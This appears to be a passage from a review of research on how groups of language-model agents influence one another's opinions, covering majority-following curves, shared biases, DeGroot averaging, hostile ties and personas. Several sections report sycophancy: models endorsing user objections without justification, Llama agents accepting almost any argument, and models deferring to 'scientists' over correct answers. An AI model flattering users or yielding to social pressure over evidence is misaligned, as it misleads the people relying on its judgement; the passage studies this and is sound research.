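Researchers who lack a baseline can build a substitute by shuffling the data in a way that breaks only the link under study, then checking whether the result changes. Li and colleagues used this method to test whether agents write more of what earns approval. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the top and bottom 30% by score (upvotes minus downvotes), and measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the well-received ones and away from the others. Then they randomly reassigned the scores among the same ten posts and repeated the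 calculation. The agent's own drift is the same in both versions, so a gap between them would suggest that feedback mattered, but the two distributions were nearly the same.

To test the effect of direct contact, Li and colleagues compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, and measured whether its writing became more similar to that post. Because two agents may start writing about the same news on the same day without influencing each other, they also ran the calculation with randomly chosen posts from that day on which the agent had not commented. Again the real and random results largely overlapped.

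A shuffle can rule out an alternative explanation only if the shuffled data preserve its effect. Drawing random posts from the same day controls for the day's news, but not for agents choosing what they comment on. An agent may comment just as its interest in a subject is peaking, and its later posts would then drift away from the subject anyway, which could mask real influence. The outcome measured here was also broad, so an agent that was persuaded on a specific point but kept posting about its usual subjects would show almost no change.

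A known date can also substitute for a baseline. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) compared the diversity of people's messages to chatbots before and after OpenAI released new GPT versions. It found sudden, lasting drops after release dates, though diversity also increased over time in some cases. Slow cultural change is a less likely explanation for a sudden drop than for a gradual one. But a release can also attract different users and encourage different tasks, so the drop may reflect those changes rather than any influence on what people believe.

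### Validity

All of these numbers depend on the models' answers, which can change with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o's Martingale Score for step-by-step forecasting was 0.002 with no added instructions and 0.090 when the prompt told it to hold to its prior belief. Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list. Using the same wording with and without contact between the models removes some of these effects, but the size of the shift may still depend on the phrasing. Repeating the test with several phrasings and shuffled options would show how much the result varies.

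The contact condition always includes extra text, which may itself shift the agents' beliefs. In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, only the influenced agents read a prompt that mentioned recommendation counts, and the mention alone might lead them to treat popularity as relevant. A control in which every song has the same count would separate the effect of mentioning counts from the effect of their values.

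Embedding scores can also reflect style instead of meaning, depending on the model that produces the embeddings, as Su and colleagues note. Agents that read one another may adopt the same phrases, formatting and tone while still disagreeing. "Vaccination should be mandatory" and "vaccination should not be mandatory" share nearly all their words but state opposite views. Li and colleagues repeated their tests on short word sequences as well as embeddings, which helps to separate style from content. For a question with definite sides, asking each agent for its position is more direct.

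Finally, agents in one group are not independent observations, because they react to a shared history. A run with 720 agents gives one outcome, and eight runs give eight outcomes, not 5,760. Hashemi and colleagues are similarly cautious with their 48 songs in eight groups, which make 384 pairs of figures. They decline to run a significance test that would treat those pairs as independent. If groups were equally likely to move either way after contact, all eight would move in a direction specified beforehand about 0.4% of the time. With only four groups, all four would do so about 6% of the time, so even a unanimous result would miss the conventional 5% threshold.

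## How does an AI system change its answer when it sees what others answered?

Two numbers describe much of how an agent reacts to other agents' choices: how strongly it follows the majority, and how far it leans one way by itself. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured the strength of majority-following in a deliberately simple experiment. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Science Advances* in 2026.

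Each group consists of copies of one model. Half the agents start with the option "k" and half with "z", letters chosen because nothing favours either. At each step the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, under random names, with the letter each supports. The prompt calls them "your friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier steps and doesn't see its own current choice. Nobody tells it to agree or rewards it for agreeing. Its reply becomes its new choice. One round is as many steps as there are agents, so each agent chooses about once per round.

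With 50 agents and ten rounds, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Groups running Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it within ten rounds.

When the researchers named the two options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes". Even meaningless letters produced a slight preference, so the researchers randomly swapped the two labels during each run to cancel it out.

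### The majority-force curve

In nine of the ten models, an agent's chance of picking an option followed roughly the same S-shaped curve. (GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and sometimes went against small majorities.) A follow-up study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a term for the model's own preference:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

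- P(m) is the probability that the agent picks the first option.
- m is the net opinion. If 60% hold the first option and 40% the second, m is 0.2.
- β is the *majority force*, which measures how closely the choice follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very high values it almost always sides with the majority.
- h is the *intrinsic bias*, the model's own lean, with positive values favouring the first option. It uses the same scale as m, so h = −0.3 exactly offsets a 65–35 majority for the first option.
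- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0.

The first experiment has no h, because swapping the labels removes it.

If β = 2, h = 0 and m = 0.2, then tanh(0.4) is about 0.38 and P is about 0.69. This means that when 60% of the group holds an option, the next agent picks it about 69% of the time. If the model also has a bias of h = −0.3 against that option, the probability drops to about 0.40, and the agent usually goes against the majority.

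Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. Their results for magnets therefore also apply to any group of agents that follows the curve.

### Why β = 1 is the threshold

Suppose each agent copied one randomly chosen peer. If 60% of peers chose an option, the agent would choose it 60% of the time, and on average the majority would stay the same size. For a group to move towards agreement, agents have to pick the leading option at a higher rate than its current share.

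With no bias, the average lean of a new choice is tanh(βm), which is close to βm when the group is nearly evenly split. Replacing an old choice with a new one therefore changes the lead at a rate of about (β − 1)m. If β is below 1, any lead tends to shrink, and the group hovers around an even split. If β is above 1, a small accidental lead tends to grow until it reaches the point where m = tanh(βm). For a very large group, the formula gives:

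| β | Chance of picking an option that 60% hold | Share at which the larger camp settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | just under 60% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 62% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% |

Complete agreement takes more than this, because agents still stray occasionally. In a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), or roughly 0.018 when β = 2. That is about one stray per round among 50 agents, but 18 among 1,000. Keeping the expected number of strays below one per round requires

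β > (log N)/2,

where N is the number of agents and log is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by comparing the typical size of fluctuations with the group's distance from unanimity. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the time needed to agree grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will in practice never become unanimous.

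### How large a group can agree

In most of the models in the first study, β fell as groups grew. The required force rises with size, so at some point the two cross, and that size is the estimated limit for consensus. De Marzo and colleagues plot β for each model and size without listing the values, but at the limit β must equal (log N)/2, which gives the last column here:

| Model | Estimated consensus limit | β at that size |
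|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents | about 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 1,000, the largest size tested | above 3.5 |

At the other end, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku could not follow a majority even in groups of 20.

A second experiment illustrates the limit of 30. The researchers gave 150 Llama agents ten rounds to agree. When the agents failed, the researchers divided them by opinion and ran each group separately, repeating this until the groups were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

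The limits rose steeply with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This pattern is based on only a handful of models, and GPT-4 Turbo's measured time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. The researchers also compare the limits with Dunbar's number, a debated estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because people coordinate through conversation, institutions and shared goals. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

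All ten models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. The follow-up study covers nine models, most of them newer, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. It uses 100 pairs of real positions, such as "gun control" and "gun rights" or "cats" and "dogs", instead of the letters. The curve again fitted almost all combinations of model and topic. In each of three model families, the larger model usually had the higher β, though the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5.

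The follow-up casts doubt on the idea that larger groups weaken conformity, though it gives no new consensus limits. In the three models that the researchers tested with 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. If β didn't depend on group size, the limit for an unbiased group would be e^(2β), or about 400 agents for β = 3. The prompt and the options also changed, so it is hard to know whether newer models behave differently. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the minimum, in the models that offered a setting for it. Both studies therefore describe quick answers, and an agent that reasons at length may respond differently to the same list.

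Bias can favor one position while the majority holds another. If β is high enough, the group can then stay for a long time with a position that its members would not choose alone. A later section covers this case.

### Shared bias can look like conformity

If agents have a strong preference for the same answer, they will agree whether or not they influence one another. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) tested three small models on a grid where each agent saw only its four neighbours' states, "yes" or "no", and said which state it wanted. The study estimated the influence of the neighbours separately from the model's own preference, and the preference dominated in all three models.

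For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), the fitted numbers convert to a β of about 1.4 and an h of about 2. Since m can't go below −1, no majority could outweigh that bias. Even when all four neighbours say "no", the formula gives the agent a 94% chance of saying "yes". The grid therefore becomes nearly unanimous even though the neighbours' pull is weak compared with the bias. De Nobili also swapped the meaning of the two words in half the runs. In two of the three models the outcome flipped almost symmetrically, as expected if the agents were following the word "yes" rather than its meaning.

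These models are small, and the labels "yes" and "no" produced a strong bias in the first majority-force experiment. Less loaded options would probably give the neighbours more weight. But a similar problem arises in conversation. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports that pairs of agents moved closer together as they talked, in every model except Grok. Typically both moved towards a position specific to the topic, mostly in the first round, and agents that started further away moved more. Two agents moving towards the same position will get closer even if neither has much influence on the other.

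### Which arguments agents accept

The curve weights every peer's choice equally and leaves out reasons. *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025) studied agents that argue, and found that groups consistently converged on agreement and that agents accepted some views more readily than others. Details are in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), apparently an earlier version of the same study.

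The 140 agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after every part has been replaced. The researchers wanted a question without a scientific answer, because models tend to converge on what they have learned is true. Each agent had a position from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its position and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. A listener that accepted the argument moved one point towards the speaker's position.

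Groups that started with positions spread evenly over the scale ended up agreeing with the statement, whether it was that the ship stays the same or that it becomes different. The agents therefore moved toward agreeing with whatever statement they were discussing, and had no consistent view about ships. This is a bias like h, but it depends on the form of the question.

The two models reached this result differently. Agents running Mistral 7B usually accepted arguments in favour of the statement and seldom accepted arguments against it. Agents running Llama 3 8B accepted almost anything, and those that agreed with the statement accepted even strongly opposed views every time. "Selective agreement" describes Mistral well, but Llama's behaviour looks much closer to the sycophancy that the earlier version reported. In a later paper, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*,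 Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) told agents how their neighbours' opinions were distributed, and also found that two models differed substantially in how much this affected them.

Speakers commonly relied on fallacies of relevance, in which the premises don't adequately support the conclusion, and also appealed to emotion or to someone's credibility. Cau and Pansanella conclude that fallacies, especially those of relevance and credibility, measurably helped change opinions. The agents often failed to check the reasons they were given, or accepted the position anyway.

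### Combining private evidence with others' beliefs

In practice, agents often have their own information. *Non-Bayesian social learning* is a mathematical model of how members of a network combine this information with their neighbours' beliefs. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, a study by Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, tests whether agents behave as this mathematical model predicts.

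In each round of the model, the agent first uses Bayes' theorem to update its belief with a new piece of private evidence. It then takes a geometric average of its own belief and its neighbours' beliefs, weighted by how much it trusts each, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent thinks two films are equally likely, then gets a clue that is three times as likely if film A is correct. Its odds for A become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Its only neighbour gives A a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. The agent then takes the geometric mean of the two odds, weighting them equally, and gets √(3 × ⅔) ≈ 1.41, a probability of about 0.59. This second step makes the model non-Bayesian, because the agent averages the beliefs without working out what evidence lay behind its neighbour's. A fully Bayesian agent would work that out, so that it could count new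 evidence in full and repeated evidence only once.

Firsova and colleagues asked two networks of AI agents, one with 12 agents and the other with 23, to identify a film from three candidates. The agents ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a descriptive tag such as "crime" and gave each film a probability, then saw its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own. They made the larger network's task harder by splitting some tags into single words and occasionally supplying a tag from the wrong film. To calculate the model's predictions, they asked gpt-oss-120b separately what each tag implied and gave all neighbours equal weight. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

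The agents' beliefs stayed close to the predictions, and the gap did not widen over the 15 rounds. In both networks the beliefs concentrated on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*. The theory predicts this if the network is connected, no single clue is decisive, no agent rules out the right film at the start, and for each wrong film, at least one agent's clues distinguish it from the right one.

The test has some weaknesses. The prompts divided each round into the model's two steps, so the agents did not have to find that structure themselves. The evidence mostly pointed to the right film, so many sensible rules would have picked it. Firsova and colleagues did not compare the model with an alternative, such as an ordinary average of probabilities. The two rules differ most when one agent is nearly certain. If one agent says 0.99 and the other 0.5, an ordinary average gives 0.75 and a geometric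 one gives 0.91. An experiment using such cases would show which rule the agents follow more closely.

### Why agents conform

Researchers have proposed several explanations for conformity, and three of them make different predictions.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which training on human approval can encourage. If sycophancy drives conformity, the same claim should sway a model more when it comes from the user than when it is one of several answers to assess. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found this in *Challenging the Evaluator*, where models endorsed a counterargument more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they saw both answers side by side. Casual objections also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the casual ones gave no justification. Neither difference is easy to explain as a response to evidence. The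 result concerns users, but many agent systems deliver other agents' messages in the part of the conversation reserved for the user, so the effect may carry over.

Sycophancy explains the majority-force experiments less naturally, because the person asking expresses no view in them. It could still play a part if the model takes a list of friends' opinions as a hint about which answer is welcome. In the follow-up study, De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings on three models, presenting the list as the views of fellow assistants, as survey results, as a group discussion and in a bare form. The S-shaped curve appeared with every wording, although β and h varied.

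Conformity can also be a *reasonable inference*, because other agents' answers are evidence if those agents are often right. An agent that reasoned this way could produce the same S-shaped curve. Suppose each of N peers independently picks the right option with probability p, and the agent chooses each option as often as it thinks that option is right. Each extra vote multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which works out to

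β = (N/2) × log(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.55, β would be about 1 for 10 peers and 5 for 50. It should grow in proportion to group size, because a 60–40 split among 500 independent judges is far stronger evidence than the same split among 10. But the measured β fell as groups grew in most of the older models, and rose only slightly, if at all, in the newer ones. Agents therefore seem to respond mainly to the proportion of votes rather than the number. That would be sensible if they assumed that their peers share errors, since extra votes would then add little information, but it would not explain why β fell. The letter experiment also had no right answer to infer.

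When a question has a right answer, how a model responds to others' answers depends partly on who gave them. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments. Models judged simple images, for example choosing which of two lines matched a third in length. They were always right when they answered alone. When told that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, and did so more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than of "kids" or "chatbots". The models may have been giving more weight to sources they inferred were more reliable, but scientists have no special skill at comparing two lines, and deference to status would produce the same pattern.

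The third explanation is *copying salient text*. Language models learn to continue patterns, so a prompt with thirty k's and twenty z's may make "k" more likely whatever the letters stand for. But the group's identity also affects the model's answer, even though the wrong answer shown is the same whether scientists or children gave it. This suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation.

De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether models could count the letters. They showed models a sequence of k's and z's and asked which letter was more frequent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 95% of 51-letter sequences with a randomly chosen split, and on 80% of near-balanced 501-letter sequences. Poor counting therefore does not explain its low β, since it could identify the majority but did not follow one when the letters were other agents' opinions. The result also suggests that seeing one letter more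 often is not always enough to make a model choose it. GPT-4 Turbo, which conformed far more, was right on only 75% of the near-balanced 501-letter sequences. For models like it, β may partly reflect misjudged counts, because an agent that always sided with the majority but misread close splits would also produce an S-shaped curve.

In the counting test, the agent is told to name the majority letter, so the test can't measure how strongly repetition influences a model that is free to choose. A more direct test would present the same list as something irrelevant, such as the labels on a row of lockers, and ask the agent to pick a letter. Any preference for the more common letter would come from the text alone, and subtracting it from the result with "friends" would give an estimate of the social part of the effect.

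## When does a group agree, and when does it split?

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest mathematical model of agreement, in which each member of a group repeatedly averages the opinions of the members it hears from. Almost any connected group that does this reaches consensus, so the model also helps show what must be different about a group that stays divided.

### Repeated averaging

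In a simple example, three agents have opinions between 0 (against) and 1 (for). In each round, every agent's new opinion is a weighted average, with a weight of 2/3 on its own opinion and 1/6 on each of the other two. A and B start at 0, and C starts at 1. After one round, A's opinion is 2/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/6.

| Round | A | B | C | Gap between C and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
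| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The disagreement halves each round, and the agents meet at 1/3.

The speed depends only on the weights. Put them in a table with one row per agent, and the table's eigenvalues are the factors by which different patterns of opinion shrink in each round. The largest is always 1, because a group in full agreement stays where it is. The second-largest in absolute size, λ₂, is the factor for the disagreement that fades most slowly. Here it is 1/2. In general, the number of rounds needed to halve the disagreement is

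halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|).

If each agent gave its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and each of the others' a weight of 0.1, λ₂ would be 0.7 and the halving time would be just under two rounds. At λ₂ = 0.9, the halving time is 6.6 rounds. Networks with few links tend to have a λ₂ close to 1 because opinions take many rounds to reach distant members.

The three agents meet at the plain average of their starting opinions because they all have equal influence. Otherwise the meeting point is a weighted average that favours the more influential members. Suppose one agent keeps 0.9 of its own opinion and takes 0.1 from a partner, while the partner splits its weight evenly. The first agent's starting opinion then counts for 5/6 of the final one. Consensus is certain as long as influence can travel from every member to every other and at least one member keeps some weight on its own view. (Two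 agents that simply copied each other would swap opinions forever.)

### The averaging model and language models

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested these predictions on groups of 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents exchanged written statements for 80 rounds on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism, euthanasia and remote work. Each agent started out for, neutral on or against the topic. The prompt also set the weight each agent should give its own previous opinion, usually 80% or 60%, with the rest shared equally among its neighbours. A separate model then scored every statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

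Disagreement fell exponentially, and its halving time closely followed the formula across 110 runs with different networks and weights. By the end, the average standard deviation within a group was 0.083. Part of this result comes from the models following the prompt, because the final standard deviation was about twice as large when the researchers removed the percentages.

DeGroot's weighted average poorly predicted where the agents' opinions would meet, missing their final opinions by 0.32 on a scale of length 1. When the researchers sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the model's predictions were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The outcome depended on the topic. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started mostly in favour could still turn against it. Groups discussing veganism showed the opposite pattern, tending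 towards approval.

A small addition to the averaging model would produce both results. Suppose that in each round the three agents above also moved 5% of the way towards b, an opinion that their shared language model tends to produce. Their disagreement would be multiplied by 0.475 each round instead of 0.5, which would be hard to notice. But the starting average would lose 5% of its remaining weight each round, leaving less than 2% after 80 rounds. The group would still converge at about the speed set by the network, but it would end up at b.

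### Rules that keep a group divided

A shared bias changes the value the agents converge on, but they still agree. Research on human opinion suggests several other possible causes of lasting division. The first four additions below can be compared by applying each to the same three agents, again starting from 0, 0 and 1.

| Added to plain averaging | Gap after one round | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
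| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Shared bias: 5% weight on b = 0 | 0.48 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Stubbornness: 20% weight on one's own starting opinion | 0.60 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.56 |
| Preference for similar partners: a neighbour's weight falls by a factor of e^(−3 × difference) | 0.97 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Limited tolerance: ignore anyone more than 0.5 away | 1.00 | 0, 0, 1 |

*Stubbornness*, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added to the averaging model in 1990, leaves a permanent gap between agents because each is always drawn back to its initial opinion. This form of *preference for similar partners*, or homophily, only delays agreement, because dissimilar agents always keep a little influence on each other. Closing half the gap takes about ten rounds. Under *limited tolerance*, known as bounded confidence, agents ignore opinions beyond some distance from their own, so two camps can stop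 affecting each other.

With hostile ties, an agent moves away from whatever the other agent says. A group can stay split indefinitely if it has two camps, with friendly ties within each camp and hostile ties between them. Not every pattern of hostile ties allows a stable split. If three agents all have hostile ties with one another, at least two of them must still share a position on a yes-or-no question.

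Finally, a group can stay divided without any hostility when its members have opposite leanings. If half the personas are firmly left-wing and half firmly right-wing, each half may keep returning to its own position.

### Which rule fits language models best

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues compared several of these mechanisms in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026). They simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control, using models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each agent wrote posts after reading a random sample of its neighbours' earlier posts. The researchers converted the posts into numerical opinions, fitted eight versions of the averaging model, and tested each version on runs not used for fitting.

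Adding a shared bias reduced the cumulative error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The error increased only for Gemma on climate change, and only slightly. Adding stubbornness made almost no difference. The fitted weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompt repeated the agent's assigned stance before every post, which could have made agents look more stubborn than they were. Adding a preference for similar opinions changed the error by a few percent at most.

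Neighbours influenced agents much more in some cases than in others. On gun control, Gemma's neighbour weight was 0.16 and its bias weight was 0.17, while Llama's were 0.004 and 0.29, so the Llama agents barely responded to one another. In several combinations of model and topic, versions with no interaction predicted the group's opinions best.

These results are better evidence of where a group's average opinion goes than of whether the group splits. The bias term hardly improved predictions of the variance of opinions, which a split would raise. The test of homophily was also narrow. Because the program chose posts at random, agents could give more weight to similar views but couldn't seek out similar partners. Probine and colleagues didn't fit a model with a strict tolerance limit either, though they cite a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues in which such a model described single rounds of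 interaction well. They also warn that the bias term may absorb effects of the prompts and of the way they scored opinions.

### Friendly and unfriendly ties

*Physics of Agents* is the largest of these studies, and it includes both hostile ties and distinct personas. El and colleagues simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents, running every combination of four models, 60 questions and ten networks four times. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each agent typically had three or four neighbours. In the random networks, every tie was friendly or hostile, and the prompt separated messages from sources the agent "tends to agree with" from those it "tends to disagree with". After reading the messages, the agent voted again without reasoning step by step. This continued for eight rounds, and agents had no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the latest messages contained.

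The researchers describe each vote with a formula closely related to the majority-force curve. Count every neighbour as +1 or −1 according to its position. Let F be the sum over friendly neighbours and U the sum over unfriendly ones. Then

P(agent chooses +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−H)), where H = aF + uU + g.

Here a and u are the weights of friendly and unfriendly neighbours, and g is the agent's own lean, which the researchers estimate from its persona and the question. Unfriendly neighbours push the agent away from their answer if u is negative, but attract it despite their label if u is positive. For example, an agent with no lean, a = 2 and u = 0.4 says yes with a probability of 83% if its one friendly neighbour says yes and its one unfriendly neighbour says no. The probability rises to 92% if both say yes.

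The fitted weights were:

| Model | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.36 |

Only GPT-4o-mini, and only on political statements, clearly moved away from the views of its supposed opponents, and this effect was much weaker than the influence of friends. Hostile ties this weak can't keep two camps apart, which helps explain why the share of groups in consensus kept growing from round to round.

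### How well the formula predicts opinions

Agents rarely change their minds, so a rule that always predicts "no change" looks accurate. To correct for this, El and colleagues scored changes and non-changes separately for each of the two positions, then averaged the four results. Always predicting no change scores 50% on this measure for a single round. The ranges below cover all four models and both kinds of question, and come from questions the researchers did not use for fitting.

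| Predictor | Next round | All eight rounds from the starting opinions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 54–65% |
| Persona and question only | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Group average, ignoring the network | 55–74% | 55–67% |
| Network, with unfriendly ties as exact opposites of friendly ones | 51–78% | 48–69% |
| Network, with separate weights | 75–86% | 63–76% |

Separate weights clearly improve predictions of the next round. The formula also transferred to networks with other shapes, with 85% to 98% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini. The advantage is smaller over eight rounds because each error affects the next prediction. The group average had slightly higher plain accuracy than the network formula over those rounds for Gemma and Qwen on mathematics.

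El and colleagues posed a different problem from Probine and colleagues, which helps explain why "persona and question only" scored poorly while Probine and colleagues' models without interaction did so well. Probine and colleagues estimated a separate bias for each topic and then tested it on new runs about the same topic. El and colleagues had to infer an agent's lean on questions that were not used in the fitting. They had also selected questions on which the agents' repeated answers were most mixed, which removes many of the cases where a model has a strong bias. Neighbours will look more important on questions where the model itself has no firm preference.

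To test larger groups and newer models, El and colleagues put 64 agents in one network, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with each persona appearing once in each half. After refitting, the formula scored 81.9% on political statements and 80.0% on mathematics when predicting the next round. When predicting over eight rounds, it scored 70.4% on political statements and 67.4% on mathematics, where using the group average scored higher, at 70.9%. The experiment used the same network for fitting and testing, with one run per question, so it is evidence that this kind of formula can describe newer models, but not that the fitted formula would transfer to another mixed group.

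Because repeated runs of the same group often end differently, the researchers also used the formula to simulate random runs and compared their outcomes with those of the actual runs, such as how many groups kept or overturned their initial majority. The predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. Individual agents switched back and forth too often in the simulations, but these errors largely cancelled out in the group results. The formula can therefore estimate how often groups of a certain kind will overturn their majority, but it cannot reliably predict which groups will.

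### Conviction, politics and mathematics

Conviction rose over the eight rounds for every model and both kinds of question. To explain this, El and colleagues divided H by a "temperature" that makes choices more random as it increases. Above a critical temperature, simulated groups stay near an even split. Below it, small leads grow until the group settles into strong positions, much as groups do when the majority force exceeds 1. The fitted formula was below the critical temperature in all eight cases. However, the researchers had picked questions on which agents began undecided, which left plenty of room for conviction to rise.

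Three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements. The researchers tracked six statements where agreeing is the left-leaning answer and six where it is the right-leaning one, so that a general tendency to agree would cancel out.

| Model | Groups leaning right at the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% |
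| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | slightly lower |

All four models played the same 32 personas, so the personas alone can't account for the differences between the models. The drift is also separate from the starting position, since most GPT-4o-mini groups were still on the left at the end. The result may not hold for other issues, because there were only 12 statements, all from American politics or closely tied to it.

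Groups tended to move towards the right answer in mathematics. To explain this, El and colleagues refitted the formula with separate weights for neighbours who were currently right and those who were wrong. In every model, friendly neighbours pulled harder when they were right (for Qwen, 2.04 against 1.78), and unfriendly neighbours pushed harder when they were wrong.

The agents may instead have found the right answer by looking at the problem again. The fit would wrongly attribute this to the influence of correct neighbours, because the formula's estimate of an agent's own lean has no information about which option is correct on a new problem. Having the same agents vote eight times without any messages would separate the two effects. Some of the movement in mathematics was also unrelated to the content of the answers. The correct option was equally often in either position, yet support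 for one position among the Llama agents fell from 39% to 16%.

### Job titles, different models and personalities

Using different models may make a group of agents more diverse than assigning them personas, which is the usual method. Savcisens and colleagues compared the two in CoevolveSim, a simulation of 48 agents judging 20 medical statements, such as whether terbutaline is used to treat asthma. The revised version of their paper reports 2,560 simulations. Some groups consisted of copies of one general Llama model, with or without randomly assigned roles such as "chemist". Others mixed that model with up to 14 versions of it further trained on subjects such as medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity.

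Assigning roles roughly doubled how far agents' beliefs moved in each round, but much of the movement was back and forth. The largest camp's share of the group grew by only 3 or 4 percentage points over ten rounds. The share had little room to grow, because 65% of these groups were unanimous before any exchange.

Groups with specialists started with an average of 70% of their members in the largest camp, and that share grew by 17 to 19 points. They still ended less united than the groups with roles alone, so the larger increase doesn't show that mixing models promotes agreement. Giving specialists roles that matched their training, such as "mathematician" for a model trained on mathematics, had no detectable effect.

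In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found much larger effects from personas. The study covers 991 simulations of 100 agents each, with six language models and six contested topics. Each agent's persona included levels of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The agents posted on a simulated social network, could follow and unfollow one another, and reported their opinions privately.

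Variety of personality had the largest effects. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but were less segregated, meaning that agents interacted more with others who disagreed. Societies of similar personalities were closer to what Bin Tareaf calls consensual echo chambers. Whether variety appears to increase or reduce polarisation therefore depends on whether a study measures spread or segregation. Greater openness increased polarisation in societies low in agreeableness but reduced it in societies high in agreeableness. This interaction also appeared in a second model family, though Bin Tareaf treats the estimate from the main model with some caution.

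The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they used different personas and topics. A job title is unlikely to change an 8-billion-parameter model's output about an asthma drug, while a personality profile can easily affect how it writes about a political dispute. Bin Tareaf's agents could also change whom they followed, so personality could influence which agents read one another's outputs, whereas the network in CoevolveSim was fixed.

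These studies leave open how much network structure matters. Savcisens and colleagues found that the overall division of opinion predicted the growth of consensus slightly better than each agent's local neighbourhood did, but El and colleagues needed the network to predict the next round well. The findings differ partly because the first is about the size of the largest camp and the second is about individual agents. Which neighbour said what also matters more when some ties are unfriendly, and CoevolveSim had no unfriendly ties.

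### How much of the division comes from the setup

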